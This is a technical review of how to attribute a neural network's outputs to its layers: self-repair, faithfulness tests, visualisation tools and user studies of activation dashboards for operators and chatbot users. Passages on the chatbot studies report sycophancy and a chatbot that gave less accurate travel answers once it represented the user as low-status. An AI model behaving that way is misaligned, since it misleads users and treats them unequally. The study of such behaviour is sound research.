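With skip connections, the steering network begins with the pair (0.4, 0.2). Layer one adds (0.6, 0.2), which makes (1.0, 0.4). Layer two works from these larger values and adds (1.8, 0.6), which makes (2.8, 1.0). The command is 0.4 × 2.8 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 1.37 degrees. Because the last step is a weighted sum, each part of the running total has its own share:

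- Inputs: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.21
- Layer one: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.29
- Layer two: 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.87

These shares add up to the command and differ between layers, so an engineer can rank the layers without choosing a baseline. The equal-totals result no longer applies to them because part of the signal goes around each layer. Bypassing a layer also becomes straightforward, since leaving out its addition keeps the running total as it was, and the engineer doesn't have to decide which unit replaces which.

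The 0.29 degrees are only layer one's direct effect. Removing layer one would also make layer two's input smaller, and the command would fall by 0.79 degrees to 0.58. This 0.79 is layer one's total effect, with 0.29 lost directly and 0.50 lost through layer two. Layer two's direct and total effects are both 0.87 because only the output comes after it. The two total effects add up to 1.66 degrees, more than the whole command, because both include the 0.50. A display that showed them as percentages of a whole would count that 0.50 twice.

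*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) sets out the same arithmetic for a language model and adds a condition. Transformers rescale the final sum before they calculate the output, and the scale depends on all the layers together, so the shares add up only if the scale is held at its value from the original run.

### How later layers make up for a missing one

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how removing a layer changed the model's score for the most likely next word. For most layers and most statements, removal did less damage than the layer's direct effect would suggest. In a network where every layer helps, removing one should do at least as much damage as its direct effect, and possibly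 more if later layers relied on it.

When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer (a layer that brings in information from earlier words), a later attention layer often contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late layers of another kind, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where these effects were strongest, they made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the score. A layer that directly contributed 1.0 to the score would then seem to contribute only 0.3 in a removal test.

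In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models of several families and sizes compensated when they removed single attention heads (the parts of an attention layer). The amount of compensation varied greatly between texts and sometimes exceeded the removed head's original contribution. They traced some of it to the rescaling of the final sum and some to small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of the signal.

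The word "repair" suggests that the network notices the damage and reacts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing of the kind happens. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by degrees, from a dose of 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the signal for the opposite statement). The contribution of most later units they examined followed a straight line:

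contribution = the unit's own part + γ × dose

If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, which pushes against the signal even in the intact network. Suppose an early layer adds 1.0 to a score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early layer also removes the counterweight's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. The counterweight follows the same rule before and after the removal, even though the small drop makes it look as if something has repaired 70 per cent of the damage.

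Of 81 later units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative. The researchers fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and these lines also predicted the contributions at half doses fairly well. That is hard to reconcile with a backup that switches on once a signal is lost. But the researchers had chosen units whose weights favour or suppress words for true and false, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The evidence is good for this kind of task, but it doesn't show that all compensation works this way.

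The dose also explains why different replacements give different scores. Replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its average doesn't necessarily set the dose to 0. It may leave part of the signal in place for one input and reverse it for another. Two layers whose activations are both replaced with zeros may therefore lose very different amounts of signal, so their scores can't be compared fairly.

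All three studies used language models, so the 70 per cent figure can't be applied to a truck's controller. But an engineer can check for compensation in any network with skip connections by recording each later layer's direct effect before and after removing a layer. If those effects change, the removal score alone understates or overstates what the removed layer did in the intact network.

### Testing whether scores match the network

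An attribution can be calculated correctly and still describe the network poorly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of interventions on the network and those interventions put the network in states that its training prepared it for. Gradients tend to fail the first condition, because the effect of a tiny change is a poor predictor of the effect of a large one. Removing a layer tends to fail the second, because it puts the network in states that its training did not prepare it for.

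Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several influence scores with the effect of removing filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) from an image network. The correlation was 0.07 for activation alone, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation multiplied by gradient, although they warn that removing one filter at a time favours the last of these. Setting brightness by activation size would therefore show almost nothing about what the network depends on. When they removed filters in order of conductance, highest first, the network's answer changed after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters.

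Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. If engineers replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, the network loses what it learned, so a map that explains it should change. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels.

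Maps based on plain gradients changed in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same even with random weights, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Other methods gave mixed results. Maps from integrated gradients, the method conductance builds on, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. People judging by eye could easily have mistaken such a map for a good explanation.

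Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in several forms of LRP and explained it mathematically. The z⁺ rule multiplies together one table of non-negative fractions per layer. With each multiplication, the results from different starting points become more alike, so the later layers have less influence on the map. This convergence begins in the steering network. If all relevance starts at b1, the first unit of layer one gets 60 per cent of it. If all relevance starts at b2, that unit gets 100 per cent. One step further back, x1 gets 80 per cent in the first case and 67 per cent in the second. The gap between the two cases shrinks from 100 points to 40 to 13. In a deep image network, the map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the map for "King Charles Spaniel".

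Among the modified methods they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because its positive and negative scores can affect each other. The basic LRP rule also avoids the problem because it amounts to activation times gradient. Readers therefore can't tell whether the scores depend on the whole network if they know only that LRP was used.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the random-weights test depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the answer. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps show what information from the input the network used, and should not be read as scores. If so, a map can be informative and still give no basis for saying that one part mattered twice as much as another.

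Research from 2025 and 2026 has extended the tools and the tests to more kinds of network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of operations that standard software already keeps for calculating gradients, so engineers don't need to write rules for each new network design. This makes LRP easier to apply but doesn't add to its ability to rank layers.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested attributions for networks that plan vehicle routes one stop at a time, a task closer to control than labelling photographs. Disturbing the stop with the highest attribution score changed the network's next choice in about half of all steps. Three methods did almost equally well on this measure but highlighted different things, so passing a faithfulness test doesn't identify one correct explanation. For one design, disturbing the top stop changed the choice only about 1.7 times as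 often in the trained network as in one with random weights, so the scores partly reflected the network's structure and not its training.

Scores for internal parts of a network have also done worse on direction than on size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. The size of the attributions correlated with the size of the effects at only 0.26 to 0.28, and the attributions did not reliably indicate whether an effect would be positive or negative. Direction matters to someone supervising a truck, who needs to know whether a layer pushes left or right.

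### What a layer display must state

Sarpong and Commey end their survey with ten things that a study should report about its attributions, from the output it explains to the known failures of the method. They wrote the list for scores of input features, but most of it carries over to layers, with additions for skip connections and compensation. For the sequential steering network, the information behind a display could look like this:

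| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Output | Steering command for this moment, in degrees left |
| Layers | Two, each after its ReLU, with no skip connections |
| Method | Replacement of a complete layer's output |
| Reference | Average activations from recorded dry-weather drives |
| Later layers | Free to react, so scores are total effects |
| Sign and scale | Fall in the command in degrees, not rescaled |
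| Leftovers | Scores need not add up to the command |
| Tests | Change under random weights, agreement with other replacements |
| Known failures | Averages may create states the network never met in training |

For LRP, the entry for leftovers would show how much relevance went to biases and to ε. For a network with skip connections, the display should show direct and total effects separately, so that a viewer can see when a layer has a small removal score but makes a large contribution.

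Percentages are a poor choice for the screen. The bypass scores of 0.13 and 0.21 degrees would become 38 and 62 per cent, and a command ten times as large could produce the same two figures. Percentages also look like parts of a whole, which removal scores are not. "Command falls by 0.21 degrees without layer two" is longer, but Mira could understand it. If another reasonable replacement reverses the ranking, as it does here, the display should show the range of scores or omit the ranking.

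Mira also needs something to compare the number with. A fall of 0.21 degrees may be normal on a straight road in dry weather but unusual in rain. The port could use recorded drives to calculate the usual range of each layer's score in similar conditions, separately for correct and incorrect commands. If the two ranges are almost the same, the scores can't help her decide which commands to override. The port can check this before it shows anyone the display.

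## Interactive tools that display a network layer by layer

Engineers and students already use interactive programs that show what happens inside a neural network. Nobody designed these programs for an operator like Mira, but they give some idea of what a layer display could look like. Their makers have done little testing of how such displays affect people's decisions.

### ARRK's tool for driving networks

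One example is ARRK Engineering's tool for checking the networks that self-driving cars use to recognise objects. The German company describes it in a publicity text, *Blackbox neural network*. Butcher (2021) repeated most of this text in *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a trade magazine article published in May. Both texts consist of the company's own claims, and neither describes an independent check.

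The tool works with convolutional neural networks, a design widely used for pictures. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge or a patch of red, and produces a feature map, a grid that shows where the pattern occurs. According to ARRK, an engineer can inspect every layer while video runs through the network and pause the video to study a detail. The company says the program ran at a steady 5 frames per second even when it displayed 90 per cent of all possible feature maps, or roughly 10,000 images.

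ARRK also says that the engineer can adjust every weight by hand. She can turn a neuron's relevance up or down, or remove the neuron, and see at once how this affects the recognition of the object. For example, if the network stops recognising a cyclist when she sets one filter to zero, it needed that filter for this picture. She can also disturb the system in other ways, such as adding random noise or covering part of the picture.

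Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, distinguish inspecting a network's internals, which leaves them unchanged, from steering or editing them. ARRK's tool allows both inspection and editing. Mira should probably be limited to inspection, because editing the weights would produce a different controller whose driving nobody had measured. Her display could still show what a command would have been without a given layer, as long as the calculation ran on a copy of the controller.

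The network in ARRK's tool labels objects, for example as "cyclist", and other software decides whether the car brakes or turns. A filter can therefore matter a great deal for the label but not for the driving. If removing a filter makes the network label a cyclist as a pedestrian, the car should still stop. The tool described in 2021 handled only classification, though ARRK was working on object detection, which also locates the object in the picture.

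The tool's speed would also be a problem at the port. A truck travelling at 18 kilometres per hour moves a metre between frames, and Mira can't stop the truck while she looks through feature maps.

### Scoring neurons by switching them off

The tool's developer, ARRK engineer Václav Diviš, has published the calculation behind it, which makes the calculation easier to judge than the tool itself. In *Neural Criticality*, Diviš and Hrúz (2021) borrowed the idea from a safety analysis for ordinary car software, used to find parts whose failure alone could have fatal consequences. They set one neuron's weights to zero, run the picture through the network again, and score the change. In a convolutional layer, they treat a whole filter as one neuron.

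| Result without the neuron | Criticality score |
|---|---|
| Right class still wins, with lower confidence | The fall in confidence |
| Right class still wins, with higher confidence | The rise, as a negative number |
| Wrong class wins, with confidence *p* below 0.5 | 1 / (1 − *p*) |
| Wrong class wins, with confidence 0.5 or more | 2 |

If the network's confidence in "mountain bike" falls from 0.90 to 0.70 without a filter, that filter scores 0.20. If the top prediction becomes "street sign" instead, with a confidence of 0.40, the filter scores 1.67. Engineers can set a threshold below which a fall in confidence counts as zero. Diviš and Hrúz set it at zero to see every effect.

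In a test of four well-known image networks on 150 pictures of mountain bikes and 150 of street signs, masking any one of the 20 most critical filters had little effect on accuracy in the two older designs, VGG16 and ResNet50V2. In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, masking a single filter could change the answer. Most of the critical filters in these two networks were in early projection layers, which compress information into a few filters, so each one holds more of it.

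The score for a layer is an average over its filters. It measures how much a typical filter matters, which can differ greatly from how much the layer matters. If two filters detect the same edge, removing either one alone may change nothing, so both would score close to zero even if the network would fail without the pair.

For Mira, a bigger problem is that the formula requires knowing the right answer. An engineer who tests a network on labelled pictures knows it, but an operator watching live commands doesn't. Diviš and Hrúz also used only pictures for which the network gave the right class a confidence above 0.8. Their results therefore show which filters a confident and correct answer depends on, but not whether anything inside the network looks different when it is wrong, which an operator would need to see.

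Most of the remedies Diviš and Hrúz suggest don't involve a human viewer. For example, a car could keep two copies of its network's weights in memory and compare them, or run automatic plausibility checks on the most critical neurons.

In later work, Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz extended the score to networks that locate objects (*Neural Criticality Metric for Object Detection Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). They found that removing one neuron could considerably raise or lower a network's precision. They also analysed collections of driving data in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*. The trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International describes a related ARRK project in which engineers switched off neurons in a network that identified pedestrians. According to Diviš, the network did not need all of its neurons.

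There seems to be no published user test of ARRK's tool. A test would be worthwhile even though engineers are experts. *Model Science* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often misread the output of interpretability tools and became overconfident in the model. ARRK could plant a known fault in a network and measure whether engineers find it sooner with the tool than without it.

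Newer tools have much the same audience. *ChannelExplorer* (2026) helps developers find the layer or channel (the output of one filter) where a network fails to separate classes, so they can retrain that part or remove redundant filters. Huang and colleagues surveyed existing interfaces for inspecting the insides of networks and found that most serve expert auditors and few serve lay users.

Specialists like the idea of such displays. For *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2022) surveyed 200 papers and asked 27 people, nearly all with a computing background, how visualisation might help them trust machine learning. Most approved of nearly every use listed, and when asked what they would like to see, five answered "everything". But Chatzimparmpas and colleagues use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, which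 makes it hard even to ask whether a visualisation has made people trust a bad model.

### Seven visualisation tools and 31 students

In May 2026, Sharma and Rawassizadeh presented *NeuroViz*, a tool they had tested with people. It runs in a web browser and trains a small network, for example to tell three species of iris apart. Green pulses travel from the inputs to the output as the network calculates. Red pulses then carry the error back, and each weight changes when the error reaches its neuron. Users can add layers, change the number of neurons and enter their own inputs to see a prediction.

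One setting draws larger weights as thicker lines. Sharma and Rawassizadeh say this shows which connections have the most influence. Line thickness can mislead in the same way as a display of activation size, because rescaling the layers of the truck's toy controller would make the lines into the first layer much thicker without changing any command.

The participants were 31 graduate students in computer science and data science who had all studied neural networks. They compared NeuroViz with six other tools in random order, exploring each for 5 to 7 minutes with no set tasks. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires about each tool's usability, the mental effort it took and their trust in it. The five statements about trust covered whether they could rely on the tool's outputs, trust it for decision support, predict its behaviour, have confidence in its accuracy and understand what it was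 doing.

NeuroViz had the highest average trust rating, 4.20 out of 5. In a separate question, 30 students ranked five of the tools by how trustworthy their explanations were.

| Tool | Trust (1 to 5) | Adjusted *p*, compared with NeuroViz | Average rank for trustworthiness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 4.20 | – | 2.57 |
| CNN Explainer | 3.94 | 0.435 | 2.50 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 3.93 | 0.324 | 2.23 |
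| Transformer Explainer | 3.89 | 0.308 | – |
| LLM Visualization | 3.85 | 0.233 | – |
| GAN Lab | 3.82 | 0.093 | 2.87 |
| Netron | 3.63 | 0.005 | 3.77 |

For the seven tools together, the *p*-value was 0.032, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. But the students agreed very little on how to rank the tools. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.074.

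Making six comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so Sharma and Rawassizadeh multiplied each *p*-value by six. After this correction, only the difference from Netron was significant. Netron was a weak baseline because it draws the structure of a network but doesn't train it.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh corrected twice, because they adjusted the values and also divided the limit by six. The second correction does not change the results for trust, since the other five adjusted values are all above 0.05. It does affect mental effort, for which they report that no difference passed the corrected limit. With only one correction, NeuroViz required significantly less effort than five of the six tools.

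The rankings are less favourable to NeuroViz, which came third of five for trustworthiness, behind TensorFlow Playground and CNN Explainer. It is also unclear which participants used which tools. Sharma and Rawassizadeh write that each participant tried all seven tools in a single session, but also that they evaluated LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer in a separate phase, so comparisons with those two need extra caution.

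Even a clearly higher trust rating would have shown only that students felt more trust in a teaching tool. The students rated the tools, but the study didn't give them a good network and a bad one to see whether their trust differed. Users should trust a good display of a badly trained network without trusting the network itself, and a single rating of "the tool" can't separate the two. The students also had no advice to accept or reject, so the study contains no evidence about reliance.

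Nineteen of the 26 students who gave a clear answer said that the tools had changed how transparent neural networks seemed to them. This is a good result for a class on neural networks, though the question covered all the tools, not just NeuroViz. Mira's controller has already finished training, and she couldn't tell from how its weights came about whether the next command will send the truck into a container.

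### The nearest tests so far

Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment that shows people how much each layer influenced a controller's decisions and then measures their reliance on the controller. A company may have run one privately, or researchers may have published one using terms that a search would miss. The closest published studies each lack an essential part of such an experiment.

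*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) tested how well people could predict how a driving controller would accelerate and change lanes. Participants saw the controller's rules as a decision tree, a paragraph of text or a neural network. They predicted the tree's actions more accurately than the network's, and found both the tree and the text quicker to use than the network. This is discouraging for layer displays, because participants had trouble predicting the network's actions even when they could see the network itself. But the experiment measured prediction, and people may be able to recognize a bad command even if they can't calculate the command themselves.

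*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports a test that is closer to a judgement of trustworthiness. Thirty-one students watched videos of two programs playing the game Breakout, one with a robust strategy and one that had learned to depend on irrelevant green dots. Without highlights, 11 students picked the robust program. When they watched again with highlights on the parts of the picture that each program was using, 18 picked it. Everyone saw the highlighted version second, so some of the improvement may have come from watching twice. The highlights also showed the influence of parts of the picture rather than layers, and the students judged only one pair of programs.

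Other studies show why trust ratings alone would not be enough. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people trusted a chatbot more after seeing a display of its activations but were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared a dashboard with a conversational system for explaining warnings about attacks on drones. Trust was about equal, but people who could question the system were less likely to stand by a right answer when the system was wrong. Huang and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations often have a negligible effect on over-reliance and calibrated trust.

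### The missing experiment

A direct test could use a simulator of Mira's port in which a neural network steers the truck. The researchers would first have to check that the layer scores tend to differ between right and wrong commands.

The participants should be people who supervise vehicles or machines at work, all with the same training, and a computer should assign them to displays at random. Suppose operators without a display catch 60 per cent of faulty commands, and the port wants to know whether a layer display raises this to 70. Each operator faces 20 faulty commands. If operators' true abilities have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, luck over 20 commands raises the spread in their scores to about 23. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, each group then needs:

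2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23² / 10² ≈ 83 people

The whole NeuroViz study had 31 participants. With that many people in each group, the display would have to raise the figure by about 16 points for researchers to have the same chance of detecting the effect. Five groups of 83 would require 415 operators, more than most ports employ. Researchers could run the full experiment with trained novices and repeat the most important comparison with operators. The novices' results might not carry over, because an experienced driver like Tom has more confidence in his own steering.

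All groups would see the camera picture and the command. One group would also have an interactive display where they could select a layer and see what the command would have been without it. Each of the other four groups would see one of the following.

| Added to the screen | What the comparison with the interactive display tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the layer display changes decisions at all |
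| How often the controller is right in the current weather | Whether simpler information works as well |
| The same layer scores, with nothing to select | Whether interaction helps |
| An interactive display with scores from another moment | Whether operators use what the scores show |

The last comparison matters most. The borrowed scores should come from a moment with a similar command so that the display looks normal, and the researchers should tell participants about the substitution afterwards. Suppose operators catch 12 of 20 faulty commands with no display, and 15 with either the real or the borrowed scores. The display would have helped only by making them more watchful, and a flashing light might do the same for much less money.

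Each operator would supervise the truck through 100 short stretches, in mixed order:

- 70 with right commands and ordinary layer scores
- 10 with right commands and unusual layer scores
- 10 with wrong commands and unusual layer scores
- 10 with wrong commands and ordinary layer scores

The last group would include dangers that the sensors miss but the camera shows, such as a fallen pallet. An operator who took over whenever the scores looked unusual would catch half of the wrong commands and interrupt 10 right ones. To do better, she would have to look at the camera picture too.

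The errors must come from the network itself, because if researchers replaced the network's good command with a bad one, the layer scores would explain a command that the truck never received. Researchers could instead try to cause errors with rain, reflective containers or the kind of noise that ARRK's tool adds to pictures, and keep the cases in which the network goes wrong. Most of the errors should occur in rain, so that well-calibrated trust would be lower there.

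The main results would be how many of the 20 wrong commands operators stop in time and how many of the 80 right ones they interrupt. Researchers should decide in advance how many needless interruptions they would accept to prevent one error. They should also record what operators do after taking over, including whether they slow down or stop.

Other measures would help explain the results. Operators could rate their trust and self-confidence after every 20 stretches and estimate how often the controller is right in each kind of weather. A short quiz could test whether they understand the scores, and eye tracking could show whether the display draws their attention away from the camera. Measuring RAIR and RSR would require a separate session in which the simulator pauses and prompts operators to make their own choice first.

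*CRiDiT* (2026), a test system that tracks both people's trust and a machine's performance, shows why trust ratings shouldn't be the main result. Participants did not revise their trust on 16 of 25 occasions when the machine got worse. A constant on-screen warning had almost no observable effect by itself. An experimenter chose when to show the other prompts, so it is unclear how much of any change they caused. Random assignment at the port would avoid that problem.

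The display might also work better if it stayed closed most of the time. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that explanations are particularly effective when users ask for them or when a system does something unexpected. Researchers could test this in a final uninterrupted drive of an hour or more with only two or three wrong commands. The main test has an error in every fifth stretch, which gives operators good reason to keep checking, but on a normal shift they may go hours without seeing one.

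## Showing chatbot users the model's internal activations

Engineers and students choose to look inside neural networks, but a port would show Mira a layer display whether or not she was curious. The closest evidence about people like her comes from studies of chatbot users. Only three of the eleven interfaces in the survey by Huang and colleagues are for lay users. All three translate a chatbot's activations into everyday words such as "female" or "empathetic", and researchers have tested each with people.

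### A chatbot's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, the earliest of the three. Next to an ordinary chat window, TalkTuner shows how the network represents the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage that changes as the conversation goes on. Users can also override an entry, for example by fixing gender at "male", and get a new answer.

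The percentages come from probes, simple classifiers that estimate one attribute from a layer's activations. To train them, the researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender and other attributes. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

A probe can pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use. Chen and colleagues therefore shifted the activations towards one group or another and checked whether the answers changed to match. They had GPT-4, a separate language model, match each pair of answers to the two groups. With the better of two sets of probes, it was correct on 93 to 100 per cent of questions, depending on the attribute. In one case, the answer to a question about getting to Hawaii first included both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers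 set socioeconomic status to low, the answer stated that no direct flights existed.

Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, then used the chatbot to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. After six turns, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

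Participants' trust rose or fell depending on what the dashboard showed. Ten linked their trust to whether the chatbot had guessed their traits correctly. Three found that answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male, and one woman said it made her sad that the settings that produced a better answer didn't match her own profile. Trust that can rise or fall is a better sign than trust that only rises. But participants may have based some of their trust on the wrong evidence, since correctly guessing someone's age doesn't make an exercise plan safer. The study also didn't measure whether people rejected more bad advice.

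The dashboard helped one man understand why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him. He hadn't mentioned his gender, and the dashboard showed that the network represented him as a woman, so he could see that the advice rested on a mistake.

### Turning a trait into a direction

*Neural Transparency*, by Sheer Karny, Anthony Baez and Pat Pataranutaporn at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, deals with the chatbot's own character. Many people create personal chatbots by writing a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Someone who asks for a supportive companion may get one that agrees with everything, a fault called sycophancy. The paper's interface uses the model's activations to predict eight of the chatbot's traits before the first chat: empathy, sociability, encouragement, humour, formality, sycophancy, toxicity and hallucination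 (making things up).

The researchers locate each trait in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, by comparing opposites. For empathy, the steps are:

1. A second model writes five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair asking for compassion and the other for detachment. It also writes 40 questions that bring out the trait, such as how to support a friend who has lost a job.
2. Llama answers every question under every prompt, which makes 400 answers, while the software records its activations.
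3. A third model rates how empathetic each answer is, and the researchers discard answers that don't fit their prompt.
4. The researchers average the activations for the compassionate answers, do the same for the cold ones, and subtract the second average from the first.

The result is a list of numbers, one for each unit in a layer, which they treat as a direction. To score a user's system prompt, they take the activations *a* at its last token (a word or part of a word) and measure how far these extend in the trait's direction *b*:

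score = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists unit by unit and adding the products, and ‖*b*‖ is the length of *b*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose a layer has only two units. Their average activations are 6 and 4 in compassionate answers and 2 and 1 in cold ones. Subtracting the cold averages from the compassionate ones gives the direction (4, 3), whose length is √(16 + 9) = 5. If a user's system prompt produces activations of 3 and 2, the prompt's score is (3 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 3.6.

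To make traits comparable, the researchers divide each positive score by the highest score they could get from prompts written to bring out the trait. If the highest score for empathy was 7.2, the user would see a score of 3.6 as "empathetic, 50 per cent". They scale negative scores the same way and show them under the opposite label, such as "unempathetic".

The results appear as a sunburst, a circular chart around a picture the user chose for the chatbot. An inner ring groups the traits into desirable (green), harmful (red) and neutral (grey). Each trait has a wedge that extends further outward for higher scores. Pointing at a wedge brings up a definition and a percentage.

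To check the scores, the researchers had a language model write system prompts that expressed each trait at levels from 1 to 5. The level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variance in the scores for five traits, about 56 per cent for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34 per cent for hallucination. The chart is least reliable for hallucination, one of the dangers it is supposed to reveal. The check compared the scores with the wording of the prompts, not with what the chatbot then wrote, so it only partly tests whether the display is faithful.

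### Eighty people design a companion

The researchers recruited 80 adults in the United States and asked each to write a system prompt for a chatbot that could give emotional support. Before seeing any chart, participants predicted the chatbot's traits and rated their trust and how well they could foresee unintended behaviour. The software then showed the sunburst to 42 of them, chosen at random, and a plain list of trait definitions to the other 38. Everyone chatted for ten minutes, with the option to rewrite the prompt at any point, and then answered closing questions.

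| | List of definitions | Sunburst | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after the chat (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | 0.042 |
| Got the character they wanted (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | 0.315 |
| Versions of the system prompt | 1.58 | 1.64 | 0.783 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 | 0.452 |

The difference in trust had an effect size (*d*) of 0.46, just under half a standard deviation. The groups did not differ significantly in their confidence that they could predict unintended behaviour (*p* = 0.525), and their finished chatbots had similar trait scores. Participants still rated the sunburst highly, giving it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again.

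Participants' predictions in the study differed significantly from the chatbots' scores for 11 of the 15 trait labels analysed. Each of the eight traits had two labels, such as "honest" and "sycophantic", but "toxic" was left out because no chatbot scored as toxic. Participants expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy and seriousness.

The researchers conclude that users can't reliably predict a chatbot's behaviour from its system prompt. But all participants made these predictions before the sunburst appeared, and none repeated them afterwards. The result therefore supports having some kind of display but provides no evidence that this one works.

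The gap between people's predictions and the scores may not mean that people were wrong about their chatbots. Predictions were positively correlated with the scores for all 15 labels, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. They differed from the scores in level, which depends on where the scale puts its zero. The formula doesn't require zero to be halfway between a trait and its opposite. In the two-unit example, the average cold answer has a score of 2.2, so the chart would label it 31 per cent empathetic. The check against prompt levels can't detect a misplaced zero, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the share of variance explained.

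Other features of the scale could have the same effect. Shorter prompts produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning. The researchers also acknowledge that their coarse rating scale may have made predictions look too extreme.

### Informed or merely reassured

The researchers attribute the extra trust to "procedural transparency", meaning that people saw measurable evidence of how their prompt affected the network. They argue that the sunburst didn't make anyone overconfident, because people's confidence in predicting the chatbot didn't rise. In their view, such a display can support informed consent even when it gives users no extra control.

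Alternatively, the sunburst chart may have reassured people without informing them. If it had informed them, some should have used it to rewrite their prompts, give the chatbot a different character or predict its behavior more confidently. The study found no sign of any of these. Trust should also have been higher among people whose chart showed an honest chatbot than among those whose chart showed a sycophantic one. The researchers had the data to make this comparison but don't report it.

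The unchanged confidence doesn't support their case, because reassurance would also raise trust without making people feel better at predicting. They themselves mention comfort as a possible explanation. The extra trust may still have been deserved, since emotional support is a fairly easy task for a chatbot. But the two groups' chatbots had similar scores, so either one group trusted too little or the other trusted too much. The study didn't measure performance, so it can't show which.

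The sunburst may also have had no effect on trust. The people who saw it had trusted their chatbots slightly more than the other group beforehand. That difference was not significant (*p* = 0.193), but it could account for part of the later difference. The change in trust from before to after also did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.437). Trust was one of four closing questions that both groups answered, and correcting for four comparisons raises its *p*-value to 0.17. Reassurance fits these results better than information does, but the evidence that trust changed is weak.

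Even a display that informs people may not change their decisions. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links a language model's claims to evidence in research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface (*d* = 0.44), possibly because it showed some of them errors, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly.

### A chart that follows the conversation

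A chatbot's character can drift during a long conversation, which a chart based only on the system prompt can't show. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) therefore calculated new scores after every user message, just before the model began its answer. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and scored six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romantic tone, sophistication and how robotic the chatbot is. Prompt levels now explained at least 90 per cent of the variance for every trait.

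The researchers tested two displays. The static display was a sunburst chart that was based on the system prompt and stayed the same throughout the chat. The dynamic display redrew the chart after each message, highlighted the trait that had just changed most, and traced one trait over the whole conversation in a second panel.

Each of the 246 participants had two ten-minute chats, one with a plain assistant and one with a bold character willing to play any role. Nobody had a display in the first chat. In the second, 81 people again had none, 85 had the static display and 80 had the dynamic one. They rated the six traits after reading the system prompt and again after chatting. Karny and colleagues put ratings and scores on the same scale from −1 to 1 and calculated:

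calibration error = √(average over the six traits of (rating − score)²)

Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Someone who is 0.3 off on five traits and 0.9 off on the sixth has an error of 0.46, although their average miss is 0.4.

In the first chat, errors were typically between 0.6 and 0.7. The table gives effect sizes for the second chat, with the main outcome in the last row. Negative numbers mean smaller errors.

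| Rating | Compared with | Either display or none | Dynamic or static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Starting score | −0.49 | not reported |
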